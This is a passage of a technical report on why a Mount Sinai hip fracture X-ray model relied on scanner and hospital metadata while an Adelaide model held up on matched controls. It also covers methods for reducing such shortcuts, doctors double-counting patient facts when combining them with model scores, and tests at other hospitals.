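Labels taken from reports, which could also refer to a fracture outside the hip, may have rewarded the model for using clues other than a visible break. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) describes a similar effect in knee MRI. Adjusting a model's scores according to how often each finding occurred on each type of scanner raised the AUC by 0.003 against labels from reports, but brought no consistent gain against the reference labels used to check agreement with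 the images. This is probably because radiologists at different sites differ in how often they write down a finding, and the scanner is a clue to the site. The effect was tiny, but it shows how information about the scanner can help a model predict what radiologists will report without helping it read the image.

Wrong labels would also lower the score on a matched test, which could weaken the conclusion even for the Mount Sinai model. Suppose 30% of the images labelled as fractures showed no break. A model that detected visible breaks perfectly would rank the other 70% above all the controls and do no better than chance on the mislabelled 30%, for an AUC of 0.85. A weaker model, with an AUC of 0.80 on visible breaks, would score 0.71. The perfect model would fall to 0.58, the top of the reported confidence interval, only if 84% of the images labelled as fractures showed no break. Wrong labels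 are therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong ability to detect fractures, though they could have hidden a weak one.

The metadata were also incomplete. The researchers labeled missing categories "missing", estimated missing body mass indexes from other data, and replaced other missing numbers with the median. Two patients could therefore appear to match although their true values differed. But poor matching would generally preserve some of the original association between metadata and fracture, which the model could still use. Such errors would tend to keep the AUC up, so they are a poor explanation for its fall to 0.52.

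### Harder controls

The fully matched controls were also harder to distinguish from fracture patients for reasons unrelated to scanners. The average age in the matched set was 74, and a fall was recorded for 40% of the images, compared with 19% in the full test set. Older people who have fallen are more likely to have thin bones and worn joints, whether or not they have broken a hip.

*The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* argues that matching makes controls resemble patients in everything related to the matched variable, so a valid sign of disease can look weaker than it is. If the Mount Sinai model had been detecting thin bone, a real risk factor for fracture, matching on age would have made that sign less useful for telling the two groups apart.

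This could explain part of the fall, but it less convincingly explains a score at chance. Thin bone indicates a higher risk of fracture, but the model's task was to detect the fracture itself. If the labels were right, the matched controls had no fractures, so a model that could detect fractures should still have ranked most fracture images above the control images.

In *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012) used simulations and data on critically ill patients. They found that standard analyses of matched studies underestimated how well a marker predicted disease on its own, especially when the marker was closely related to the matched risk factors.

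However, they use "performance" to mean how well the marker works in the whole population, where a link with risk factors helps it. For the patients in the Mount Sinai study, 0.78 is still the better estimate of that performance. The 0.52 measures how well the model told fracture patients from non-fracture patients with similar records, which matters more to a doctor who has already seen the record.

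### Room for a weak real signal

The matched AUC may also be biased because of how the researchers calculated it. They compared each fracture image with every control in the set, including controls from other scanners, rather than only with its own match. Janes and Pepe (2008) warn in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* that an analysis of matched data can be biased unless it also adjusts for the matched variables.

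*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) illustrates the bias with simulated data from two medical centres. The marker was equally accurate in both centres, but healthy people in one centre tended to have higher values. Combining the data made the marker look too accurate when the share of patients with the disease differed between the centres, and less accurate than it was in either centre when the share was 50% in both. The fully matched Mount Sinai set resembles the 50% case.

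An extreme example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model ranks a fracture image above a control from the same scanner 80% of the time, but scores every image from scanner A above every image from scanner B. If each scanner supplies half the fracture images and half the controls, half of all fracture-control pairs come from different scanners. The fracture image scores higher in half of those pairs, so the overall AUC is 0.65. With six equally common scanners, one pair in six would come from the same scanner, and the AUC would be 0.55.

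The fully matched set included images from six scanners, and the confidence interval for its AUC of 0.52 includes 0.55, so the model may have detected some fractures. The real effect was probably smaller than in the example, which assumes that the scanner outweighs everything else in the score and that all six machines were equally common. A model like this would still depend heavily on the scanner.

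The comparison of inputs is also evidence against a strong hidden signal. A regression that already includes the scanner can adjust for differences between machines. If the image features had separated fractures from controls well within each scanner, adding them to the hospital process variables should have raised the AUC, but it did not. A weaker signal is still possible because the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 in the other comparison. Calculating the AUC separately for each scanner, or comparing each fracture only with its own match, would check this more directly.

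The confidence interval, from 0.46 to 0.58, is also consistent with a weak signal. It is probably too narrow, because the 411 images in the fully matched set came from 186 patients, and images of the same patient are not independent. Janes and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related observations, which here would be patients. A true AUC of 0.60 would not be surprising, but it would still be far below 0.78.

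A stricter test would reverse the association between metadata and fracture instead of only removing it. Müller and Berens illustrate shortcut learning with an example in which a correlation in the training data is reversed in the test data. In the two-scanner example, researchers could test the model on one fracture from scanner A and ten from scanner B, with ten controls from A and one from B. The model that recognised only the scanner would then score 0.09. Harder controls would lower a model's score towards 0.5 but not normally far below it, so a very low score would be strong evidence of a shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues balanced the associations but did not reverse them.

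## Why a second hip fracture model passed the matching test

The Adelaide model, which Gale and colleagues described two years before the Mount Sinai study, kept its accuracy on matched controls, but the Mount Sinai model did not. The two models differ in their images, labels, patients and design, and any of these differences could explain the results.

### From a pelvic X-ray to a fracture score

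Gale and colleagues used all the pelvic X-rays that the Royal Adelaide Hospital took between 2005 and 2015, on many kinds of equipment. A case often included other images, such as side views of the hip or X-rays of the chest and spine. Three small networks therefore prepared the images before a fourth classified them.

The first network selected the frontal view of the pelvis and discarded everything else. The researchers trained it on 581 cases, and it was more than 99% accurate on 300 others. The second network located the neck of the femur, the narrow stretch of bone below the ball of the joint, and cropped the image around it. The crop measured 1,024 pixels on each side, out of more than 3,000 in the full X-ray, and kept the bone's original detail. If the full X-ray were shrunk to the Mount Sinai model's 299-pixel input, the same region would be only about 100 pixels wide. The researchers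 checked a sample of crops by hand and found that 97% contained the whole required region.

The third network excluded cases with metal implants from earlier hip operations, which Gale and colleagues treated as a separate diagnostic problem. This also removed a possible shortcut, because surgeons use metal to repair broken hips.

The fourth network was a DenseNet, a type of CNN with extra connections that pass the output of early layers directly to later ones. It had 172 layers but only 1.4 million adjustable numbers, because each layer was very narrow. The researchers trained it from scratch on 45,492 images of single hips, without first training it on photographs. During training, they slightly shifted, rotated and skewed the images and altered their brightness by histogram matching, which adjusts an image to give it a mix of dark and light pixels similar to another image's. Each of these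 techniques raised the AUC on a separate validation set by about 0.01.

The network was also trained to locate the fracture, by classifying each hip as having a break inside the joint capsule, a break outside it, or no break. Information about the scanner or the department would probably do little to distinguish the two kinds of break, so this training may have led the network to rely more on the bone itself.

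### Correcting the labels

The first set of labels came from the orthopaedic surgeons' records and a keyword search of radiology reports, and was about 95% accurate. A case counted as negative unless one of the two sources mentioned a fracture, so most of the errors were missed fractures. Since 19% of the test patients had a fracture, a 5% error rate could mean that up to a quarter of the patients with fractures were initially mislabelled.

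Reviewing every case by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a model to find likely errors. They trained it on the flawed labels and collected the images that were labeled negative but that it classified as fractures. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist on the team, reviewed these cases and corrected the labels. The team repeated this process several times, then did it once for images that were labeled positive but that the model classified as negative. Label accuracy on the test set rose to more than 99.9%, although Oakden-Rayner had reviewed only 3,371 cases, or 7.4% of the data.

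If a fracture was absent from the records and the model also failed to detect it, a review of this kind would leave the X-ray labelled negative. The researchers avoided this problem in the test set by having a radiologist check every case against all the available records.

The test set contained 3,354 hip images from emergency patients, 348 of them with a fracture, and the model's AUC was 0.994. At one operating point, it detected 95% of the fractures, and 92% of the images it flagged had a fracture. For the hospital's original radiology reports, the figures were 97% and 93%. The radiologists had an advantage in this comparison because they could often consult other views and later scans.

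### The result on matched controls

Badgeley and colleagues applied their matching procedure to the Adelaide test images. The Adelaide model's AUC was 0.99 with random controls (95% confidence interval 0.99–1.0) and 0.99 with fully matched controls (0.98–1.0). The difference was not significant (p = 0.14), and they concluded that the model did not depend on the matched variables.

Such a stable result is unusual. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) reports matched tests for eight chest X-ray findings, and the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.18 for all eight. For a collapsed lung, it fell from 0.88 to 0.72.

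However, "fully matched" meant less in Adelaide than at Mount Sinai because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables. Matching on only a few variables can miss a problem, as it did at Mount Sinai, where the model seemed sound when the researchers matched only on age and sex. All the Adelaide test images also came from the emergency department, so even the random controls were already matched on department, and further matching could reveal less.

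The make-up of the test set provides stronger evidence that the model detected something in the hip itself. Each case supplied one image of each hip, so the controls included the intact hips of the fracture patients. A patient's two images shared the same scanner, age, order and waiting time. A program that could tell from metadata exactly which patients had a fracture, but not which hip was broken, would rank the fracture images above the controls from other patients and tie them with the fracture patients' intact hips. If every fracture patient had one broken hip, about 348 of the 3,006 controls would be these intact hips, and the other 2,658 would come from other patients. Ties count as half, so the program's AUC would be (2,658 + 174) / 3,006, or 0.94.

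The Adelaide model scored 0.994, so it must have used something that differed between a patient's two hips, and a fracture is the obvious candidate. It could also have used some metadata, because a model that slightly raised the scores of both hips when the patient seemed to be at high risk could still rank almost every broken hip first.

### Why two models cannot settle the cause

Badgeley and colleagues attribute the different results to training data and modelling. The table lists the main differences. The number of Adelaide fracture images is estimated from the reported share of patients with a fracture, about 12%, assuming one broken hip per patient.

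| | Mount Sinai model | Adelaide model |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the X-ray used | Whole image | Crop around the neck of the femur |
| Input size in pixels | 299 × 299 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Source of the labels | Reports read by a program | Surgical records and reports, corrected by a radiologist |
| Fracture images in training | 572 | About 2,700 |
| Fracture rate in the emergency department | 4% | 19% |
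| Network | Trained on photographs, filters left unchanged | Trained from scratch on hip X-rays |

The small images, unchanged filters, report-based labels and shortage of fractures could each have made the Mount Sinai model rely on metadata. Cropping is another possible explanation, because it removes markers and text at the edge of the image.

The patient mix affects how useful a shortcut is. Hospital process variables were more strongly associated with fracture at Mount Sinai than at Adelaide. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that Mount Sinai's images came from a wider range of clinical settings, or that the city's patients and their access to care varied more. They add that Americans who cannot afford care elsewhere may go to an emergency department with long-standing or minor problems, which would lower the fracture rate there. But they overstate one contrast by describing the Adelaide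 patients as emergency patients, since only the test set was limited to them and the training data also included inpatients and outpatients.

Treating each of the six rows as a choice between two options gives 64 possible combinations, and the comparison covers two of them. Cropping alone could have made the difference, or it could have had no effect and the labels could have mattered most. Some changes might also work only together. For example, a larger input would help little if the labels were wrong.

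Gale and colleagues compared several networks on the same images. Networks pre-trained on other pictures, which required smaller inputs, had a validation AUC 0.035 lower than the DenseNet's, as did a ten-layer network. The AUC gap between the two hospitals' models was about 0.21, so neither input size nor pre-training seems to explain all of it. But the comparison with pre-trained networks changed both at once, and it measured overall accuracy, not dependence on metadata.

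A more informative experiment would train each design separately on each hospital's images and run a matched test on all four models. If the Adelaide design failed when trained on Mount Sinai images, the data would be the more likely reason the original models' results differed, and if it passed, the more likely reason would be the design. Separating the effects of cropping and resolution, or of label quality and the number of fractures, would require training more versions. Researchers have tried many of these changes separately on other X-rays, though usually without a matched test.

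### Covering markers and cropping to the anatomy

Paul Yi and colleagues tested the effect of X-ray markers that identify the side of the body or the radiographer. They trained three CNNs to tell normal from abnormal X-rays of the arm and shoulder, using a collection of 40,561 images, according to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*. One network received the original images, another received images with the markers covered by a black box, and the third received only the markers.

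The markers alone gave an AUC of 0.638, so they carried some information about the diagnosis. A radiologist examined heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a score, for 500 test images. The network trained on the original images emphasised the markers in 89% of them. When the markers were covered, the heatmaps emphasised bones and other anatomy in 91%. Covering the markers raised the AUC only from 0.844 to 0.857, so the first network had apparently used them but could have performed about as well without them.

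Cropping is a more thorough version of the same remedy, but it leaves many traces of an image's origin. Dack and Dai blacked out everything except the heart, lungs and main vessels in chest X-rays, and a network still identified the source collection with 99% accuracy. The Adelaide crops could also have contained information about the scanner, but Gale and colleagues did not train a model to predict the scanner, so it is unknown whether they did.

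A crop can also remove signs of disease. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a network on whole chest X-rays and then hid parts of the test images. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the AUC was 0.86 with the lungs blanked out and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. These scores don't necessarily show that the network used a shortcut, because the fluid can lie outside a mask drawn along the edge of the lungs. When the visible area was a rectangle containing the lungs, the AUC was 0.91.

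Training on cropped images did not make Sourget and colleagues' models more reliable on a second collection. The AUC for effusion there was 0.72 after training on whole images, 0.67 after training on the rectangle and 0.53 after training on the exact lung outline. Part of the drop may have occurred because the second collection's images were not cropped, while the last two models had been trained only on cropped ones.

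Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, masked the training and test images in the same way and found smaller drops in performance. With a tight mask around the lungs, the average AUC for five abnormalities fell from 0.794 to 0.786 in one network and from 0.783 to 0.777 in another. A looser mask recovered most of the loss. In the first network, it also raised the AUC for recognising normal X-rays from 0.772 to 0.791. All the images came from one collection, so the experiment could not show whether masking would help at another hospital.

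The experiment closest to the hip models concerns fractures at the top of the shin bone. In *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, Na and Ahn (2026) trained a network to sort these fractures into six types. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers for each type, averaged across the six types. Guessing would give 0.167.

| Visible part of the knee X-ray | Balanced accuracy |
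|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.297 |
| Shin bone only, everything else blacked out | 0.367 |
| Everything except the shin bone | 0.257 |
| Enlarged crop around the shin bone | 0.345 |

Blacking out the surroundings improved the result by 0.071 (95% confidence interval 0.031–0.111), although the bone appeared at the same size as in the whole image. Enlarging the bone as well brought no further gain. This suggests that removing the surroundings can help a fracture model even without an increase in resolution. The evidence comes from only 128 fracture patients, and experts, who would not be available in routine use, drew the bone outlines.

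Cropping helped less with the simpler task of telling patients with one of these fractures from patients without one. The network scored 0.833 on the cropped images, and a regression that received no pixels scored 0.814. There were too few patients and repetitions for this small difference to prove that the two were equally good, but it makes a high score on cropped bone weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the fracture.

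### Resolution and earlier training

Larger images have mixed effects. In *LUMINA*, Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks on breast X-rays at 224 and 512 pixels to tell cancers from benign cases. With a single view, one network's AUC rose from 0.907 to 0.921 at the larger size, and another's fell from 0.874 to 0.867. Both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.04. A fracture line may lose more detail than a tumour when the image is shrunk, so the result does not transfer directly to hips.

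A network's earlier training may change how much shortcuts affect it, even when it does not change accuracy. Sourget and colleagues cite work by Juodelyte and colleagues that compared networks first trained on everyday photographs with networks first trained on medical images. The two performed similarly on standard tests, but shortcuts affected the photograph-trained networks more. This is consistent with the Mount Sinai result, although the Adelaide network had no earlier training of either kind.

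Some evidence suggests that the data matter more than the network. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison by Rafferty and Rajan across four chest X-ray collections, in which no network design was consistently robust when the collection changed. They concluded that the main causes of failure were in the datasets, including inaccurate labels and differences between institutions. The same could be true of the hip models, but their designs differed from each other far more than standard networks do.

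### Rebalancing the training data

Researchers can rebalance training data in two ways, but only one targets a confounder. The simpler way, which doesn't, evens out the numbers of diseased and healthy cases, for instance by repeating the rare ones. If most fractures come from scanner A, repeating every fracture image leaves the association between scanner and fracture intact.

Rebalancing may also bring little benefit. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) compared several such methods on chest X-rays and health records. In tests that never put the same patient's data in both the training and test sets, the average effect on F2, a measure of accuracy that gives extra weight to finding diseased cases, was between −0.002 and +0.006. Rebalancing also made the predicted probabilities worse, raising the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted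 probability and the outcome, by 0.02 to 0.08. That is a large increase, since always predicting the disease's average frequency, without rebalancing, would have scored about 0.08. Repeating the 572 Mount Sinai fracture images would therefore be a poor substitute for collecting new ones.

The other way is to balance combinations of disease and confounder. If scanner A took 100 fracture images out of 1,000 and scanner B took 10 out of 1,000, repeating each of B's fracture images about ten times would make the fracture rates nearly equal. The scanner would then barely predict the label during training, but the network would still have only ten different fracture images from scanner B to learn from.

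Müller and Berens tested this kind of rebalancing on chest X-rays, with effusion as the disease and the patient's sex as the confounder, and on two other image datasets. They also tried splitting a network's features into one group for the disease and another for the confounder, and penalizing the network during training when the groups shared information. The best models combined both methods and resisted shortcuts better than models that used rebalancing alone.

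Other attempts have produced no gain. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) altered X-rays to hide traces of age and sex. One version gave the lowest accuracy of any method for the worst-served group of patients. Another performed about as well as balanced sampling, and both performed about as well as using the unaltered images.

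Synthetic images could supply the missing combinations. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. Adding such images to the training data removed a shortcut in which models used one disease to predict another. A similar program could in principle add fractures to images from every scanner, if its edits left no trace that a model could learn.

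### Removing information about the scanner

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the scanner or hospital from a network's features. A second classifier learns to identify the hospital from those features, while the main network's weights are adjusted to make this harder. If the method works perfectly, the features still predict the disease but not where the image came from.

*Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (Bolhassani, Furtado and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to elbow fractures, using a large public collection and a smaller set from the University of Louisville. On Louisville images, ordinary training on the combined data gave an AUC of 0.719, and adversarial training gave 0.831. On the public collection, adversarial training gave an AUC of 0.893, slightly below the 0.905 for a network trained on that collection alone. The Louisville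 test set had only 80 cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, measured how well adversarial training removed source information from a network's features. A simple classifier identified the source of a chest X-ray from these features with 98.9% accuracy before the training and 85.0% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The average AUC for pneumonia on a separate collection fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and its standard deviation across three runs rose from 0.020 to 0.096. The AUC on another collection rose, but that test included only eight patients with pneumonia.

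The method can reduce accuracy because the scanner and the disease are genuinely associated. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* reports that subtracting each scanner's average from a knee MRI model's scores after training lowered the AUC by 0.038 to 0.049. Some scanners had examined more patients with the abnormalities, and the subtraction removed that difference. A similar correction at Mount Sinai could lower the AUC on ordinary patients even if it made the model better at recognising fractures.

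Harmonisation changes images so that those from different machines look alike. Pan and colleagues matched the brightness of breast X-rays from six manufacturers, ignoring the black background, and accuracy improved in all three tasks. The histogram matching in the Adelaide training had a similar purpose.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained less consistent results in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, using a network that adjusts each image's overall brightness curve. They trained a breast density classifier on images from one scanner and tested it on images from two others. On one, harmonisation raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.89, although a standard display setting had already raised it to 0.80. On the other, the AUC was 0.90 before and after, and results for the least and most dense breasts got worse. The harmonising network's training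 data included no such breasts from that scanner, and the network appears to have corrected unusual anatomy as if it were an exposure fault.

Lu and colleagues also tried the method on pneumonia. The share of alarms that were real rose from 55% to 71%, but the share of pneumonia cases detected fell from 97% to 73%. A hospital might accept that tradeoff for some uses, but would be unlikely to accept it for detecting hip fractures.

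## What happens when a doctor combines the model's score with the same patient facts

The Mount Sinai model's score could still help to rank ordinary patients even though it came largely from metadata. But a doctor who also reads the patient's record already knows, for example, that she is 82 and fell. If the score is high because the image contains traces of her age and her fall, it adds little to what the doctor knows. A doctor who treats the score as separate evidence about the bone counts the same facts twice and overestimates the risk.

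### Counting a fall twice

The size of the error is easiest to calculate in odds, the number of patients with a fracture divided by the number without. A risk of 4%, the fracture rate among Mount Sinai's emergency patients, means odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common it is in patients with a fracture as in patients without. If a fall is four times as common in patients with a fracture, the odds for a patient who fell are 4 to 24, a risk of 14%.

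Suppose a high score from the model is also three times as common in patients with a fracture as in patients without one. A doctor who treats the score and the fall as independent multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 12 to 24, a risk of 33%. This is correct only if the ratio is still 3 among patients who fell. The invented counts below, for 2,500 patients, show how it can be wrong.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Risk |
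|---|---|---|---|
| Fell, high score | 44 | 264 | 14% |
| Fell, low score | 36 | 216 | 14% |
| Did not fall, high score | 1 | 96 | 1% |
| Did not fall, low score | 19 | 1,824 | 1% |
| Total | 100 | 2,400 | 4% |

The model gave a high score to 45% of the patients with a fracture and 15% of those without, so its likelihood ratio is 3. But it detects only signs of a fall, and does so imperfectly. It gave a high score to 55% of the patients who fell and 5% of those who did not, whether or not they had a fracture. A patient who fell therefore has a 14% risk of fracture whether the score is high or low, and the doctor's estimate of 33% is more than twice the true figure.

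The overlap may also be partial. If, among patients who fell, a high score were twice as common in those with a fracture as in those without, the correct odds of a fracture would be 8 to 24, a risk of 25%.

Low scores cause the opposite error. In the table, 55% of patients with a fracture and 85% of those without had a low score, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.65. For a patient who had fallen, a doctor who multiplied by 0.65 would lower the estimated risk from 14% to 10%, although the score doesn't justify the change. An overestimate may lead to an unnecessary CT or MRI scan, while an underestimate could lead the doctor to skip a scan that would have found an occult fracture.

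A doctor's suspicion of a fracture affects the patient's route through the hospital. If the model detects traces of that route in hospital process variables and gives a high score because of them, the score can look like a second opinion even though it stems from the doctor's own suspicion.

### Naive Bayes in place of a doctor

Badgeley and colleagues simulated double counting with Naive Bayes, a rule that multiplies the odds by each piece of evidence as if the pieces were independent. This calculation gave the 33% above. They used it to combine the image model's prediction with the prediction from patient traits, reasoning that a doctor who doesn't know how a model works internally cannot allow for the overlap. They compared the result with the regression fitted to the image and the traits together, a joint model that can learn to give overlapping inputs less weight. They then repeated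 the comparison with the hospital process variables added.

| Information besides the image | AUC without the image | AUC with Naive Bayes | AUC of the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient traits | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and hospital process variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Naive Bayes did significantly worse than the joint model both times (p = 0.01 and p = 0.004), but it scored only 0.02 and 0.01 lower. It also did clearly better than the same information without the image. In this simulation, a doctor who ignored the overlap would still rank patients better with the score than without it.

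Double counting may not explain all of this small loss. The joint model could weight each of the image's ten principal components separately, whereas Naive Bayes received only a single prediction made from them, so the joint model could use details of the image that this prediction had lost. A regression fitted to the two predictions would have been a fairer comparison, because it would have differed from Naive Bayes mainly in allowing for their overlap.

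The AUC can hide a serious error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the score repeated exactly what the doctor already knew, so the same evidence was counted twice. Evidence that should multiply the odds of a fracture by 4 would multiply them by 16, and a patient with a true risk of 14% would seem to have a risk of 40%. A patient with a true risk of 1%, whose evidence pointed against a fracture, would seem to have a risk of 0.3%. Every patient would keep the same place in the ranking, so the AUC would not change. The small losses in the simulation are therefore poor evidence that the combined probabilities were nearly right. Checking that would require a calibration test, to see whether about 14% of the patients with a predicted risk of 14% have a fracture.

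The rule is also a crude substitute for a doctor. Naive Bayes estimated from the training data how informative each prediction was, then gave both full weight. A real doctor has no such estimates, may distrust the model, and probably doesn't think about which scanner took the image. Since no doctors took part, the simulation can suggest how much harm double counting would do, but not whether doctors do it.

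### Autonomous systems and aids for radiologists

Badgeley and colleagues think that a system that makes a diagnosis alone, as other researchers had proposed for detecting eye disease, can benefit from patient and process variables, and that it makes no difference whether anyone knows it uses them. A radiologist, however, weighs a score together with the patient's history and examination. Badgeley and colleagues call hidden use of the same data "undesirable" in this case, because the radiologist cannot tell how much of the score is new evidence. In the 2018 preprint, they describe the Naive Bayes result as a "more tangible reason" to make such models easier to interpret. Developers of a diagnostic aid should therefore disclose which patient and process variables its score reflects.

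The paper's view of autonomous systems seems too relaxed. A hospital that lets a model diagnose alone needs to know whether the model relies on scanner data, because if it does, replacing the scanner could change the model's accuracy.

Telling doctors that a diagnostic aid's score partly reflects age and falls would only partly solve the problem, because they still would not know whether to multiply the odds by 3, by 2 or not at all. Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the model the metadata explicitly and having it output how much of the risk comes from the image and how much from each recorded fact. The doctor could then adjust for information the model lacks. In their example, a model raises its estimate of a woman's risk because she is past menopause, and her doctor adjusts the figure because she takes hormone replacement therapy.

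A hospital could also show doctors the joint model's risk estimate and tell them to use it instead of making their own from the same facts. Neither approach would deal with information that is in the pixels but missing from the records.

### Junior doctors with and without a detection tool

Detection tools look better in studies with real doctors, though these studies were not designed to look for double counting. *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (Bonde, Kjærgaard and colleagues, 2026) tested a product with the CE mark, which certifies that it meets European requirements. Eight junior doctors from a Danish emergency department read 246 hip X-ray examinations with and without the tool. Two radiologists who specialise in bones and joints determined the correct answers.

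| Who read the X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors alone | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Junior doctors with the tool | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Tool alone | 0.99 | 0.73 |

With the tool, the doctors missed 49% fewer fractures, and seven of the eight detected more. Their specificity did not change significantly. The tool alone raised a false alarm on 27% of the fracture-free examinations, but the doctors using it did so on 9%, so on average they must have rejected at least two-thirds of its false alarms. They also rejected some correct alarms, since they missed 6% of the fractures and the tool missed 1%.

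The study's abstract does not mention patient history, symptoms or referral notes. If the doctors saw only the X-rays, they had no patient facts to count twice. Even if they had the notes, comparing results with and without the tool would measure only its overall effect. Severe double counting of alarms would probably have lowered specificity, and specificity did not fall. But sensitivity and specificity are based on yes-or-no answers, which do not show whether a doctor who answered "yes" thought the risk was 60% or 95%.

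Other fracture studies deliberately withheld patient facts from doctors. *Protocol for the AutoRayValid-RBfracture Study* (Ruitenbeek, Egnell and colleagues, 2023) criticises two of them for this, arguing that doctors do worse without clinical information than they would in practice, which exaggerates the benefit of AI. In one of the two, by Duron and colleagues, AI assistance raised emergency physicians' sensitivity from 61.3% to 74.3%. The benefit may also be smaller in practice because a doctor with the patient's record may already have some of the information in the score.

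Under the protocol for testing RBfracture, a fracture detection device, twelve readers would see the referral notes as well as the X-rays for 500 consecutive patients at each of three European hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* reports that the device improved clinicians' sensitivity. Including the notes is closer to ordinary practice, but readers get them both with and without the device, so the study cannot isolate double counting of patient facts. The readers' confidence ratings, on a four-level scale, could at least show whether the device made them too sure of wrong answers.

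Doctors can also fail to benefit fully from a good score. AuntMinnieEurope's *How AI can help improve hip fracture diagnosis* describes a study by Mawatari's group in which the AUC was 0.83 for readers alone, 0.88 for readers with the algorithm and 0.91 for the algorithm alone. The test had only 25 cases, so these differences are uncertain. If they are real, readers giving the algorithm too little weight would explain them at least as well as double counting.

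### An experiment that varied the facts and the score separately

The best evidence on how doctors combine a model's score with patient facts comes from chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from the X-ray alone, from the X-ray and clinical history, from the X-ray and a model's prediction, and from all three. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the prediction, so the researchers could measure how it changed their estimates. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

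The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. Yet on average their estimates came no closer to the correct answer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. To explain this, the researchers fitted an equation to the estimates:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

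A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap. The best-fitting version instead used the ratio that would be correct if the prediction were independent of the radiologist's own information, as Naive Bayes assumes. This suggests that the radiologists ignored the overlap. They also gave the prediction far too little weight, since b was only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for d.

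These two errors partly offset each other. With b at 0.26, a score that would multiply the odds by 3 multiplies them by only 3^0.26, or 1.33. If the doctor in the hip example made the same two errors but gave the fall its proper weight, the estimate would rise from 14% to 18% instead of 33%.

Ignoring the overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction, so the errors do not always offset each other. A middling prediction is higher than the average patient's, so on its own it looks like evidence of disease. But if a radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, the same prediction is lower than expected and should lower the radiologist's estimate. In the experiment, predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when combining the information correctly would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows more generally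 that extra information cannot make decisions worse on average for someone who combines it correctly, but it can for someone who ignores the overlap.

The evidence for double counting in this experiment is indirect. It depends on which of three equations fitted best, and the researchers did not preregister that part of the analysis. Much of the overlap probably came from the X-ray, which both the radiologist and the model used, rather than from patient facts. The prediction's effect was not significantly different whether or not radiologists had the clinical history, so there is no clear sign that they counted the history twice.

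Any detection model's score could overlap with what the doctor sees in the X-ray. If the Adelaide model gives a high score because of a visible break that the doctor has already seen, the score is not independent evidence. Matching on metadata cannot remove this overlap, so it could affect even a model that passes a matched test.

A similar experiment on hips could distinguish the two. Doctors would estimate the probability of a fracture with and without the patient's record, and with and without the model's score. Researchers would then compare the estimates with CT or MRI results. If doctors counted falls twice, a high score would lead them to overestimate the probability for patients who had fallen when the doctors saw the record, but not when they saw only the X-ray and the score. Repeating the test with a model that does not depend on metadata would show how much of the error remained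 when the doctor and the model shared only the image.

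## Tests of hip fracture models at other hospitals

The matched tests used images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, so they could not show how a model would perform elsewhere. External validation tests a finished model on data from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, where the scanners, patients and routines may differ. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the Adelaide model, but not the Mount Sinai model, on X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The Adelaide model ranked the Stanford images almost as well as those from Adelaide, but at its preset operating point it missed a quarter of the fractures.

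### The Adelaide model at Stanford

The test images came from an archive of 93,455 X-ray studies of the leg and hip, taken between 2003 and 2014. The researchers drew 146 images of single hips at random, 46 with a fracture and 100 without, and excluded 65 that showed metal implants, which the model cannot handle. This left 40 fracture images and 41 controls. Follow-up X-rays showing a surgical repair, or later cross-sectional scans, confirmed the fractures, and a radiologist checked the controls.

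The researchers did not retrain the model or change its threshold of 0.62. For comparison, they used 400 images from Adelaide emergency patients, half of them with a fracture. On those images the model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists who had no clinical information. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Test images | Threshold | Fractures missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
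|---|---|---|---|---|---|
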